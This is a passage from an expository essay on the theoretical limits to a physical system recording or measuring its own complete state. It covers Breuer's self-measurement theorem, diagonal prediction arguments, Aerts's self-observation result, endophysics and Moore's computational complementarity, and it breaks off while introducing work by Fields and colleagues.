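# Physical limits on a system measuring or recording its own complete state

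## What it would mean for a system to record its own complete state

Self-measurement is measurement in which the measuring part belongs to the system it measures. A computer does this when it inspects its own memory, as does a person who studies her own brain. An instrument that measured the whole universe would also have to measure itself, since it is part of the universe. Physicists, logicians and philosophers have asked how much such a system can find out or record about its own state, and whether that could ever be everything. They have proved several limits, under very different assumptions. These limits are compatible with the fact that ordinary computers routinely save copies of their own memory, but explaining why requires care over the words "state", "record" and "complete".

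A computer with eight bits of memory already holds a complete record of that memory in one sense, because anyone who reads the eight bits gets all eight. But this record is the memory itself, so it leaves no room for anything else. If the record occupies only the last four bits, it can take only 16 values, while the full memory can be in any of 256 states. Whatever code the designer picks, the record can be correct for at most 16 of those states.

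Suppose the first half holds 1011 and the second half is blank, 0000. The machine copies the first half into the second, and the memory becomes 10111011. If we read the new half as "the first half held 1011 and the rest was blank", it is a complete and correct record of the state before the copy, but not of the present state, because the second half is no longer blank. If we read it as "both halves hold 1011", it correctly describes the present state. So a system can contain a complete and correct description of its own present state, but it cannot do this for every state it might be in. The doubling code works for 16 states and fails for the other 240.

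Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, considers a computer that must output the full state of its universe, including itself. If the output describes the moment at which the computer holds it, the string *n* in the computer must equal an encoding of the pair ⟨*w*, *n*⟩, where *w* is the state of everything else. But that encoding is longer than *n*, and substituting it into itself produces copies within copies without end. Replacing the endless string with a short program that generates it does not help, because no computation that unpacks the program would ever finish. The problem can be avoided if the output describes an earlier moment. Wolpert proves that, in a universe that a computer can simulate at all, a computer with extendable memory can work out the complete state that it and its surroundings had at some moment, provided that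 it finishes after that moment. The extendable memory matters as much as the delay, just as the eight-bit machine needed its blank half to hold a record of the past.

### State, record and observer

The *state* of a system is everything that the physical theory in use specifies about it at one moment. In Newtonian mechanics, this is the position and momentum of every particle. A *record* is a state of some part of the world from which one can read off an earlier or present fact.

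Photographic film is a standard example of a record. In *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (2024), David Wolpert and Jens Kipper point out that we can infer a past scene from exposed film only because we also know what the film was like before exposure. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), who treat observers as ordinary physical systems in *The View from Within*, add that one must also know the interaction. For example, the same smudge on the same film would mean something else behind a different lens. Leonard Mlodinow and Todd Brun, in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (2013), require that a memory interact with what it records, so a common cause is not enough. Two clocks set by one radio signal agree, but neither is a record of the other.

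A *measurement* is an interaction that makes a record by leaving the state of one system, the instrument or observer, dependent on the state of another. This definition assumes two separate systems, an assumption that fails when a system measures itself. *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* addresses this by counting the observer as part of the system under study when the interaction changes the observer too much to neglect. The observer then has access only to a *restriction* of the whole state, which is what remains of it when one looks at only one part. For example, the restriction of 10111011 to its last four bits is 1011.

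An *inside observer* is part of the system it studies, and an *outside observer* is not. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) apply this distinction to prediction in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, arguing that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict all of it, while no subsystem inside could. Whether an observer is outside depends on the system in question, so a technician probing a computer is outside the computer but inside the universe.

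### Four different tasks

Someone who asks whether a system can know itself completely may have any of four tasks in mind, and the answers differ.

To know its present state, a system must hold a record that is correct at that same moment. This requirement is strict because acquiring the record changes the system. Recording a past state is less demanding, because the system need not still be in that state. Gonda and colleagues describe an interaction that swaps the states of an object and a piece of apparatus. Afterwards, the apparatus holds complete information about the object's earlier state, but if the apparatus's initial state was unknown, it holds none about the object's new state.

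Predicting a future state requires laws and computing time as well as facts. A record requires less. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Hutter, 2024) defines records as encoding another system's state at another time regardless of that system's dynamics, whereas a forecast depends on the dynamics. A forecast can still be easy. For example, a clock labelled "strikes at noon" carries a correct forecast about itself but hardly any information about its gears. Forecasts pose a special problem because making one is an event that may affect the thing forecast.

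Possessing a correct description of one's own design is another matter, and here the answer is largely yes. The naive objection, which *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) sets out for self-reproduction, is that the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. This instruction shows why it need not:

> Write out the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write out the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

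Anyone who follows the instruction above reproduces its text exactly. The sentence serves once as an order to carry out and once as material to copy, so no copy needs another copy inside it. Programmers write such self-printing programs for fun. Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) guarantees that they exist in any general-purpose programming language, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine from the same theorem. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, concludes that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete representation of itself.

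Svozil warns that a system that contains its own design is not omniscient, because no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether the program will ever stop. In *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, he adds that the description may have to come from outside, since a system cannot in general obtain it by self-inspection. A design also leaves out the system's present state. Phones of the same model, for example, share a design but hold different data.

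### Physical state and logical state

"Complete" also means different things for the bits and for the atoms. The *logical state* of a digital machine consists of the bits that its designers meant it to hold. Its *physical state* includes every physical detail, down to heat motion and any quantum properties. Michael Frank's *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) treats each logical state as a group of possible physical states. These groups don't overlap, and each is typically astronomically large. Some physical states, such as that of a melted chip, may belong to no group. A memory cell that holds a 1 still holds a 1 if it has a few more or fewer electrons or if its atoms jiggle differently.

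The grouping is useful because it is stable. Owen Maroney's *Generalising Landauer's Principle* requires that, under the system's normal evolution, a physical state that starts in the region for one logical state stays in that region. Computation then moves the machine between regions in a controlled way. Charles Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* that engineers make the information-bearing parts of a computer robust, so that each logical state determines the next despite small fluctuations elsewhere. A saved copy of the bits is therefore enough to resume a program, even though it omits nearly all of the machine's physical details.

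A rough calculation shows how large the omission is. A gram of silicon at room temperature has an entropy of about 0.67 joules per kelvin, or about 7 × 10²² bits of microscopic detail. Sixteen gigabytes of memory holds about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, which is smaller by a factor of several hundred billion. *Information Equation of State* (2007) also finds that a memory device's thermodynamic entropy exceeds its information content by many orders of magnitude.

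A computer can record its complete logical state while coming nowhere near recording its complete physical state. The logical state is a finite list of bits, and one can check a copy against the original. Recording exact positions and momenta would generally take infinitely many digits. In quantum theory, recording the complete state is a problem even for a single unit of memory.

### Superposition, entanglement and measurement

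A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a state *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, where *a* and *b* are complex numbers with |*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1. When neither number is zero, the state is a *superposition*. *Training Computer Scientists for the Challenges of Hybrid Quantum-Classical Computing* (2024) warns against the popular description "0 and 1 at the same time". A superposition is also not an ordinary bit whose value is unknown. Measuring the qubit for 0 or 1 gives 0 with probability |*a*|². After that result, the qubit is in the state |0⟩, and no further measurement on it can recover *a* and *b*.

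An isolated quantum system changes by *unitary evolution*, which is deterministic and reversible. Start with one qubit in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and another in |0⟩, and flip the second if the first is 1. The pair ends up in

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

This state is *entangled*, which means the pair has a definite state vector but neither qubit has one of its own. When measured alone, each qubit gives either result with equal probability. Changing the plus sign to a minus would put the pair in a different state without changing how either qubit behaves when measured alone.

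The second qubit can represent an instrument that has measured the first. Von Neumann described the first stage of measurement this way, and added a second stage, a random jump to |00⟩ or |11⟩. Unitary evolution alone never produces that jump, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Quantum Theory* traces the long dispute over how to interpret it. With or without the jump, measurement has changed the first qubit, though it would have left the qubit unchanged if it had started in |0⟩.

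### A machine that falsifies its own forecast

Another obstacle depends on almost no physics. Suppose a machine must predict its next output bit, and an inverter turns that prediction into the output. If the machine predicts 0, it outputs 1, and if it predicts 1, it outputs 0. A correct prediction *P* would have to satisfy *P* = 1 − *P*, which neither bit does. Such a machine is easy to make. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light that receives a forecast of its next flash and shows the other colour.

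Extra knowledge does not help a predictor whose printed prediction changes the outcome. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a predictor that prints 0 by default when it finds no solution. Anyone familiar with the set-up can then work out that the output will be 1. The predictor can compute this too, but it cannot print 1, because doing so would make the output 0. An outside observer avoids this problem, as Scott Aaronson notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), because she can seal her forecast in an envelope until the event is over.

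Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict while acting to disprove the prediction, and that it has no bearing on determinism. That seems right for a single box, but the argument is strong because it is general. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that for every deterministic predictor with a declared time limit, there is an experiment that defeats it. The experiment runs the predictor on a description of itself, then makes its own first output bit the opposite of the forecast. This requires only a laboratory that can run the predictor and feed its answer into the controls.

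Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Consider a table with a row for each predictor and a column for an experiment built for that predictor. Each cell holds the row predictor's forecast for the column's experiment. The diagonal cells hold each predictor's forecast for its own experiment, and each experiment's actual result reverses that forecast, so every predictor is wrong at least once. The argument requires a statement to affect the thing it describes, and a reversal that changes every possible value. Without the reversal there is no contradiction, because a machine that outputs whatever it announces is always right.

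Some proofs of physical limits on self-knowledge use this reversing step, and others only appear to. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to show that no observer can perfectly observe his own state. The count for the eight-bit memory reached a similar conclusion without an inverter, using only the fact that 16 is less than 256. Thomas Breuer's theorem in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system containing it, needs to be checked for the step, as does every other result of the kind. A limit whose proof uses the step may be only a fact of logic in a physical setting, while other limits rest on something else.

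A limit on self-recording could have several other sources. An observer inside a system is only part of it, and a part usually has fewer states than the whole. The observer's measurements may disturb what they measure, including the observer itself. Quantum theory provides no general way to copy an unknown state, so a record cannot always be a duplicate. Making room for new records means erasing old ones, and erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Contradiction, as in the case of the inverter, is a fifth possible source, and a larger memory, a gentler instrument or better cooling would not ease it.

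## Why an observer cannot tell apart all states of a system that contains it

An observer inside a system is only part of that system, and of the possible obstacles to self-recording, this one takes the least physics to state. Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* uses it to prove that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or randomly. The proof is five lines long, but the definitions it relies on need some care.

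### The theorem and its proof

Let *W* be the set of possible states of the whole system, and let *A* be the set of possible states of the observer. If the whole system is in state *s*, the observer is in state *R*(*s*), the restriction of *s* to the observer's part of the system.

After an experiment, the observer is in some final state *a*, such as a pointer standing at 7 or a pattern of charge in a memory chip. From *a*, the observer infers that the whole system is in one of the states in a set *I*(*a*), which may contain one state or many. The observer may use any amount of theory and background knowledge to make this inference. Breuer calls *I* the *inference map*.

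An experiment *distinguishes* two states *s* and *s′* if one of its possible final states, *a*, points to *s* but not *s′*, and another, *b*, points to *s′* but not *s*. In symbols, *I*(*a*) contains *s* but not *s′*, and *I*(*b*) contains *s′* but not *s*.

The theorem needs two assumptions. One is *proper inclusion*, which means that at least two different states of the whole agree on the observer's part, so that *s* ≠ *s′* but *R*(*s*) = *R*(*s′*). For example, if Jupiter were a metre further along its orbit at this instant, the solar system would be in a different state, but a thermometer on Earth could be in the same one.

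*Meshing* is the consistency condition that if *s* belongs to *I*(*a*), then *R*(*s*) = *a*. For example, an observer whose pointer stands at 7 must not conclude that the whole is in a state in which that pointer stands at 3. The condition makes sense only because the inference is about the state of the whole at the moment the observer holds the record.

The proof runs as follows.

1. By proper inclusion, there are two different states *s* and *s′* of the whole with the same restriction. Call that restriction *r*.
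2. Suppose that some experiment distinguishes them. Then it has a final state *a* that points to *s* but not to *s′*, and a final state *b* that points to *s′* but not to *s*.
3. Since *s* belongs to *I*(*a*), meshing gives *a* = *R*(*s*) = *r*.
4. Since *s′* belongs to *I*(*b*), meshing gives *b* = *R*(*s′*) = *r*.
5. So *a* and *b* are the same state, and this state both points to *s′* and does not. That is impossible, so no experiment distinguishes *s* from *s′*.

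This argument applies to any kind of state, such as a list of bits, the positions and momenta of a cloud of particles, or a quantum state, as long as each state of the whole fixes a state of the observer. It does not depend on the laws of motion either. Chance may decide which final state the observer reaches, but the two assumptions apply to that state however it came about. A long series of experiments is no better than a single one, because whatever the observer remembers of the earlier experiments must be part of its final state.

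### A three-bit example

If an observer consists of the first two bits of a three-bit system, the system has eight possible states but the observer has only four possible records.

| Observer's two bits | States of the whole that share them |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 and 001 |
| 01 | 010 and 011 |
| 10 | 100 and 101 |
| 11 | 110 and 111 |

Each row is a pair of states that the observer cannot tell apart. The eight states form 28 pairs, and the observer can tell apart the other 24. Breuer's theorem guarantees at least one indistinguishable pair but does not determine how many there are.

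An observer in state 00 could announce that the whole is in 000. This satisfies meshing and is correct whenever the third bit is 0, so it is an excellent guess if that happens in 99 cases out of 100. But the observer would announce the same thing if the whole were in 001, so it has not distinguished the two states. The doubling code for the eight-bit memory was also correct in some states without distinguishing them from others.

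Now suppose that the third bit is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1, and 0 otherwise. Only four states of the whole remain possible: 000, 011, 101 and 110. No two of them have the same first two bits, so an observer that knows the rule and is in state 01 can conclude that the whole is in 011. Proper inclusion therefore fails and the limit no longer applies, even though the observer is still only two of the three bits.

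Suppose a weaker rule lets the third bit be 0 or 1 when the first two are 00, but requires it to be 0 otherwise. Then an observer in 01, 10 or 11 knows the complete present state of the system that contains it, while an observer in 00 does not. Breuer's theorem rules out an observer that succeeds in every case, but allows one that succeeds in most cases.

A successful measurement creates a rule of this kind. Suppose the second bit is the observer's memory, the third bit is the object, and the interaction flips the second bit if the third is 1. If the memory started at 0, it ends equal to the object. The possible final states are then 000, 011, 100 and 111, so the observer's two bits determine the state of all three. If the memory could have started at either value, all eight final states are possible, and the second bit gives no information about the third.

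The swapping apparatus of Gonda and colleagues failed to reveal the object's new state for the same reason, and they point out that it applies to any theory with reversible laws. If the apparatus and object can start in any joint state, they can also end in any joint state, so the interaction cannot have correlated the two. But in the group's classical model of particles, an observer can learn the object's final state completely if the apparatus starts in one exactly known state.

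So an observer can know the complete present state of a system that contains it if it can take for granted how its memory started. Gonda and colleagues treat this as background knowledge, which need not be part of the record. If the assumption that the memory started blank is questioned, the set of possible states must again include the cases in which it did not. Proper inclusion then holds again, and so does Breuer's conclusion.

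### Why a larger observer does not help

In the example, the observer cannot tell all the states apart because eight states do not fit into four records. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, similarly argues that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent quantities that specify its state) than the whole, so it cannot distinguish all of the whole's states. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) calls this origin of the classical limit obvious. The explanation is correct for a finite memory, but the theorem also holds with infinitely many cells, where a part can have as many degrees of freedom as the whole.

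Suppose an observer consists of the even-numbered cells in an endless row of memory cells, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each holding one bit. Pairing each cell *n* with cell 2*n* matches every cell in the row with exactly one of the observer's cells, so the observer has as many cells, and as many possible states, as the whole row. An obvious code for a complete self-description would have cell 2*n* record the bit in cell *n*.

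This code is sometimes right. Suppose we choose the contents of the odd cells freely, then fill in the even cells in order so that cell 2n matches cell n. The even cells now hold a correct description of the entire row, including themselves, and there are as many rows like this as there are rows altogether. But if we then flip only cell 1, the even cells stay the same and their description becomes wrong. The two rows are different but agree on the observer's part, which is all that proper inclusion requires, so the five-line proof still works.

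The limit therefore does not depend on the observer's storage space. An outside observer with enough memory can assign its records to the system's states in any way. An inside observer cannot choose this assignment, because its record is its own present state, which the state of the whole system already determines.

The theorem does not add a great deal to the remark that a part is not the whole. Proper inclusion is close to a symbolic version of that remark, and a reader who accepts it has accepted most of the conclusion. But the remark alone does not rule out that the observer could make up for its position with a large enough memory, or that a clever enough interaction could compress the rest of the world into the observer. Meshing rules out both. The theorem also gives the exact condition under which an observer escapes the limit, which the remark does not. Under the rule about the third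 bit, the three-bit observer was still a part of the whole, yet it could read off everything.

The theorem does not measure how much the observer misses. The two states the observer cannot tell apart could differ in half of the universe or in the position of one electron. Whether the limit matters to a particular machine depends on which states it cannot distinguish, and this depends on how the machine is built.

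Later restatements of the theorem differ from the original in what they assume. In Mayburov's version, the observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole if they have the same restriction. That covers lines 2 to 5 of the proof, but does not show that such a pair exists. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* adds that at least one such pair exists for any nontrivial system and observer. For this to be true, "nontrivial" must exclude our three bits when a rule fixes the third.

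*Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) defines the inference map as taking the observer's restricted state to a state of the whole that has this restriction, so meshing holds by definition. The paper also notes that the map can be ambiguous, which is equivalent to Breuer's result. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) describes the observer's states as a subset of the states of the whole. Taken literally, this is wrong, because 01 is not one of the eight three-bit states. The error does not affect the proof, which needs only a map from one set to the other.

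In Mayburov's treatment of classical systems, the restricted state depends only on the observer's own coordinates, and the observer may use even fewer of these in the measurement itself. If our two-bit observer displays its result in its first bit alone, each display is compatible with four states of the whole rather than two, and the number of indistinguishable pairs rises from 4 to 12. The observer might still find out about its other bit indirectly, but Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) note in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* that whether this is possible depends on the laws of motion. Breuer's theorem holds either way, because it already treats the observer's whole state as available for the record.

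### Past and future states

The proof does not carry over directly to the past. Suppose the two-bit observer is now in state 01 and concludes that it was in state 00 before the experiment. That is consistent, so meshing does not apply. The eight-bit machine used this to record its earlier state.

Even so, the observer's knowledge of the past is limited. Breuer's 1998 sequel is titled *Ignorance of the own past*, and a short argument shows why such ignorance is to be expected. Suppose that the whole system is isolated and that its laws are deterministic and reversible, so that each past state leads to exactly one present state and each present state comes from exactly one past state. Two present states that the observer cannot tell apart must then have come from two different past states. Since the observer's final record is the same in both histories, the observer cannot tell those past states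 apart either. The same reasoning applies to future states, since two different present states lead to two different futures.

The eight-bit machine avoided this because its second half started blank, so it had no more possible starting states than possible records. If the second half could have started with any contents, no reversible operation on the bits would have let the machine recover all of its past states.

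An infinite memory can also avoid this limit. If the content of every cell *n* in the endless row moves to cell 2*n*, and every odd cell is then set to 0, the even cells hold a complete record of the earlier row, including what the even cells held before. The move loses no information, so it is reversible. But it never produces a row with a 1 in an odd cell, so it breaks the requirement that every present state come from some past state. It also frees infinitely many cells without erasing anything, which no finite memory can do. The extendable memory in Wolpert's result about a computer that records its universe plays a similar role.

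### Can an observer check its own accuracy?

If the observer is the entire system, restricting a state to the observer leaves that state unchanged. Different states therefore have different restrictions, and Breuer's theorem sets no limit. Such a system has a complete record of its present state only in the trivial sense that it is in that state.

Aerts sets a stronger requirement, that an observer must answer questions about itself and each answer must show up as an outcome. He considers properties that a yes-or-no test can check, and models an observation in three steps. First, the observer and the observed system interact and form a joint state. Aerts then restricts this joint state to the observer. Finally, the observer's new state indicates yes or no. An observer in a given state observes a property *perfectly* if the answer is right whatever state the observed system is in.

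Aerts adds a requirement for properties whose test has a settled answer. For every observer state that tests such a property, another observer state must give the opposite answers. He reasons that an observation is worthless if the observer would have reported the same thing anyway.

A simple device illustrates this problem. It works out the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and its lamp shows that answer if a hidden switch is set to normal, or the opposite answer if the switch is set to reversed. Suppose someone asks the device whether its switch is set to normal. If it is, the correct answer is yes and the lamp shows yes. If the switch is reversed, the correct answer is no, so the lamp again shows yes. Because the lamp shows yes in both cases, its answer can't be used to determine the switch's position.

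Aerts's proof has a similar structure. It starts from an observer that can perfectly observe one of its own properties. This ability is itself a property of the observer. If the observer could also test perfectly for the ability, it would have a reversed state in which it must report that it lacks the ability. But that report would be correct and would therefore count as a perfect observation, so the observer should have reported the opposite. Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe whether it observes perfectly. He identifies a state with the set of properties that hold in it, so no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

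The argument depends heavily on its definitions. When an observer examines something else, Aerts requires only that the observer have some state in which its answers are right. When an observer examines itself, it is also the object, so its answers must be right in every state it can be in. Those states include the reversed ones, in which the answers are wrong by construction, so the contradiction follows almost directly from the definition. One could reasonably require only that the device be right when its switch is in the normal position. This would avoid the contradiction, because the device does show the correct answer in that position.

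A weaker conclusion still holds despite this objection. A working device's "yes" gives no information about whether the device is working, because a device with the reversing fault would also show "yes". A self-test can still reveal other faults, such as a memory cell stuck at 0. Aerts also accepts that real observers can make perfect observations of many properties with a high probability of success, but on his account they cannot observe that a particular observation was perfect.

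Aerts describes his result as closely in accordance with Breuer's, but Breuer's theorem concerns the part of the system outside the observer, while Aerts's argument concerns the observer itself. The position of the hidden switch is part of the observer's own state, so two states that differ in the switch have different restrictions to the observer, and Breuer's theorem does not make them indistinguishable. Aerts's argument relies on the reversing step of a diagonal argument and would apply even if the system contained nothing but the observer.

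### Observers outside the system

Another person can find the position of the hidden switch at once by asking the device whether two and two make four. Aerts allows for such a second observer, who can establish that the first is accurate. But the second observer's accuracy must then be established too, and so must that of any third observer brought in to check the second.

In Breuer's set-up, too, the limit does not apply to an outside observer. A technician who examines our three-bit system is not part of it, so its state does not determine the state of her notebook, and meshing does not constrain her. She can write a different note for each of the eight states. However, the technician and the three bits together form a larger system, which does contain her. If her own state is the same in two states of that larger system, she cannot tell them apart.

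Breuer concludes from this that no observer can apply any physical theory to the whole world, and that the largest system to which an observer can apply a theory excludes that observer. Breuer assumes that an observer can apply a theory to a system only if some experiment lets the observer distinguish all the states the theory ascribes to that system. A theory might still hold for every part of the world, in the sense that for each part there is some observer who can apply it. Breuer calls such a theory "universally valid in the relative sense".

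Two observers who are outside each other cannot avoid this limit by sharing what they know. If the first describes the second's state to her, storing the description changes that state. If they pool their records and count as a single observer, that observer is still part of any larger system that contains them both, so the same limit applies to it.

Breuer addresses this conclusion to operationalists, who hold that a theory's content is what experiments can establish. Others need not accept it. Someone who thinks Newton's laws were true of the solar system before anybody could measure it can also accept that a theory is true of the whole world, even though nobody inside can check every detail. On this view, the theorem limits what observers can find out but does not restrict where the theory is valid.

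An operationalist could also require only that, for any two different states, some experiment can distinguish them, even if no single experiment distinguishes every pair. Breuer allows that a classical theory might meet this weaker requirement. The observer made of the first two bits cannot tell 000 from 001, but an instrument that includes the third bit can. Breuer argues that quantum theory does not meet even the weaker requirement, because two different entangled states can look the same from every part. It follows from his theorem that observers cannot measure entanglement correlations between themselves and an outside system. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer 1996) applies this result to measuring instruments.

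## Endophysics: physics as seen by an observer inside the system

Endophysics, or "physics from within", is the study of how a world appears to observers who are part of it, whereas exophysics describes the same world from outside. Breuer's theorem limits what an inside observer's record can distinguish, however the observer obtained it. Much of endophysics concerns the earlier step of finding things out by experiment. Edward Moore proved its firmest result, which is about machines with three or four states, in 1956, before anyone had coined the term "endophysics".

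### From Boscovich to Rössler

In 1755, the physicist Roger Boscovich argued that we would notice nothing if the whole universe, ourselves included, turned through the same angle or shrank in the same proportion. Our measurements only compare one part of the world with another, and our rulers would shrink along with everything we measure. Svozil (1996), in *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, presents him as one of the first researchers to worry about such questions. Breuer's proof does not cover Boscovich's case, because a shrunken observer is itself in a different state.

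Rössler, in *Endophysik*, traces a similar idea to James Clerk Maxwell. Newton's laws describe the planets equally well whether or not the observer lives on one, but with the molecules of a gas, it matters whether the observer is part of the gas. Beings made of those molecules cannot turn heat into work without a temperature difference. A person at the keyboard of a computer that simulates the gas can, by changing the tenth decimal place of one particle's position at the right moment. Rössler concludes that the second law of thermodynamics holds only for observers inside the system.

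In 1978, Tommaso Toffoli studied the role of the observer in "uniform systems", such as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. An observer in such a system must be made of the same kind of cells as everything else.

The American physicist David Finkelstein suggested that the limits on observation in both quantum theory and relativity arise because we cannot access the whole. He also described a finite machine whose state, as determined from inside, differs from its actual state. According to Wordtrade's description of a book by the German biochemist Otto Rössler, Finkelstein coined the word "endophysics" in a letter to Rössler.

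Rössler turned the idea into a research programme. We cannot step outside our own world, but we can simulate a smaller one on a computer, include an observer described down to its particles, and compare what that observer would find with what we see from outside. Rössler divides the subject into general endophysics, which looks for limits on every inside observer, and special endophysics, which depends on how a particular observer is built.

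His boldest claim, part of special endophysics, is that an observer containing indistinguishable particles would see the direction of time flicker at very small scales, and that the Schrödinger equation, which governs quantum systems, would follow from this. Some quantum effects would then result from how the observer is built.

Karl Svozil calls an observer inside a system *intrinsic* and one outside it *extrinsic*, and assumes that an extrinsic observer can examine the system without changing it.

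### Clocks built inside a grid

Svozil's work on space and time puts part of this programme in mathematical form. He uses a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which the fastest signal, a "ray", moves one cell per step. A ray that bounces between two walls serves as a clock. To synchronise two distant clocks, A and B, observers inside the automaton use Einstein's method. They send a ray from A to B and back, and adjust the clocks until they show equal times for the outward and return trips.

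Suppose both clocks drift to the right at a third of a cell per step. In Svozil's example, a ray leaves A when A's clock reads 1, reaches B when B's clock reads 4, and returns when A's clock reads 5. The outward trip seems to take three units and the return trip one, because B moves away from the ray while A moves towards it. The inhabitants assume that rays travel equally fast in both directions, so they put A's clock forward by one. The readings become 2, 4 and 6, and the inhabitants regard the clocks as synchronised, although an outside observer who can see the grid knows they are not.

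For clocks that move at *v* cells per step, this method gives the inhabitants the coordinates

*t′* = (*t* − *vx*)/√(1 − *v*²) and *x′* = (*x* − *vt*)/√(1 − *v*²),

where *t* and *x* are the time and position on the grid. These are the Lorentz transformations of special relativity. Svozil does not find this surprising, since he assumed that every observer assigns rays the same speed. He also does not require the automaton's other rules to look the same to moving observers, so the inhabitants might still detect the grid in some other way.

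### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine's state by pressing its buttons and watching its display. The experimenter knows exactly how the machine works, but not which state it starts in.

Svozil (1995), in *Undecidability everywhere?*, gives the example of a machine with three states, numbered 1 to 3, and a matching button for each. When the experimenter presses a button, the machine shows 1 if the button matches its state and 0 if not. It then moves to the state with the button's number, whatever state it was in before.

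Suppose the experimenter presses button 1. If the display shows 1, the machine started in state 1. If it shows 0, the machine started in state 2 or 3, but it is now in state 1 either way, so no later test can reveal which it was. The other buttons work the same way, so a wrong guess always leaves the experimenter unable to distinguish the other two possible starting states.

The experimenter ends up knowing the machine's present state, because she put the machine into it, but she has lost the information about its past.

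Moore's own machine has four states and two buttons, 0 and 1. Its display depends only on its current state.

| State | Display | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the display shows 1 at the start, the machine is in state 4. If it shows 0, the experimenter has to choose a button. Button 0 reveals whether the machine started in state 2, because only then does the display stay at 0. But it also sends both states 1 and 3 to state 4, so the experimenter can no longer tell them apart. Button 1 reveals whether the machine started in state 3, but it sends states 1 and 2 to the same state.

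For any two states of this machine, some experiment can therefore tell them apart, but no single experiment can identify the starting state in every case. If the machine starts in state 1, no experiment can establish that. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, distinguish this grade of the effect from one in which each state has a test that singles it out, but no test works for all of them. Svozil's three-state machine is of the second kind, since button 2, for example, always reveals whether the machine started in state 2.

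In quantum physics, two quantities are *complementary* if a precise measurement of one rules out a precise measurement of the other, as with position and momentum. Finkelstein and a co-author, S. R. Finkelstein, therefore called Moore's effect *computational complementarity*. Svozil shows that the yes-or-no questions about his three-state machine have the same logical structure as questions about an electron's spin along three directions.

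The analogy has limits. A physicist who measures an electron's spin twice in a row along the same direction gets the same result both times, but if Svozil's machine starts in state 2 and the experimenter presses button 1 twice, it shows 0 and then 1. Calude and Calude point out a deeper difference, which is that Moore's machine always has a definite state, even though the experimenter does not know it. Assuming the same of quantum systems in general contradicts the Kochen–Specker theorem, which rules out giving every measurement a fixed answer in advance that does not depend on what else one measures.

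Svozil also notes that Moore's effect needs no diagonal argument. It occurs in finite machines that are far too simple to run a program that refers to itself.

### Opening or copying the machine

An experimenter can escape the limit by opening the machine and looking at the part that stores the state, or by using identical copies in the same starting state. With two copies of Svozil's machine, she can press button 1 on one and button 2 on the other. If both show 0, the starting state was 3. Svozil says that only outside observers can use either method. He compares this restriction with the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state.

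But the experimenter in Moore's game is already outside the machine, and the sealed case limits what she can learn. An observer inside a system can often examine parts of its internal state, as when one program on a computer reads the memory that another is using. Being inside a system and having limited access to it often go together, but they are different conditions, and Moore's result depends on limited access.

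Opening a machine may also reveal less about its state than it seems to. Fields (2014), in *Building the Observer into the System*, follows the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in treating every real object as a *black box*, known to observers only through a finite list of its inputs and outputs. Opening a laptop reveals sealed components, and opening those reveals smaller ones. This matters for finding the physical state but much less for finding the logical state, because someone who wants only the bits can stop at the memory cells.

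Both machines lose information by mapping several states to one. Calude, Calude and Stefanescu (1998) conjectured that reversible machines show neither grade of complementarity. Svozil defines a reversible machine as one in which each combination of state and input leads to a different combination of next state and output.

A short argument supports the conjecture. Suppose two starting states give the same display when the experimenter presses the same button. In a reversible machine, they must lead to different next states, so pressing the button does not erase the difference between them. If every pair of states has a test that tells them apart, she can apply the test for these next states, and continue until only one starting state remains possible.

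The laws governing isolated physical systems are reversible, so when a real machine merges two states, the difference between them must remain somewhere, perhaps as heat in its casing. Moore's experimenter cannot recover it because she has only buttons and a display. Svozil adds in *Computational universes* that an experimenter in the same reversible world could restore the machine's original state by undoing the experiment, but that this would also erase what she had learned.

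### Can one component determine what another does?

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, apply similar reasoning to systems that examine themselves. They consider a finite system *S* that exchanges information with its environment *E* across a boundary. They assume that *S* and *E* are not entangled and that most parts of each are not directly involved in the exchange.

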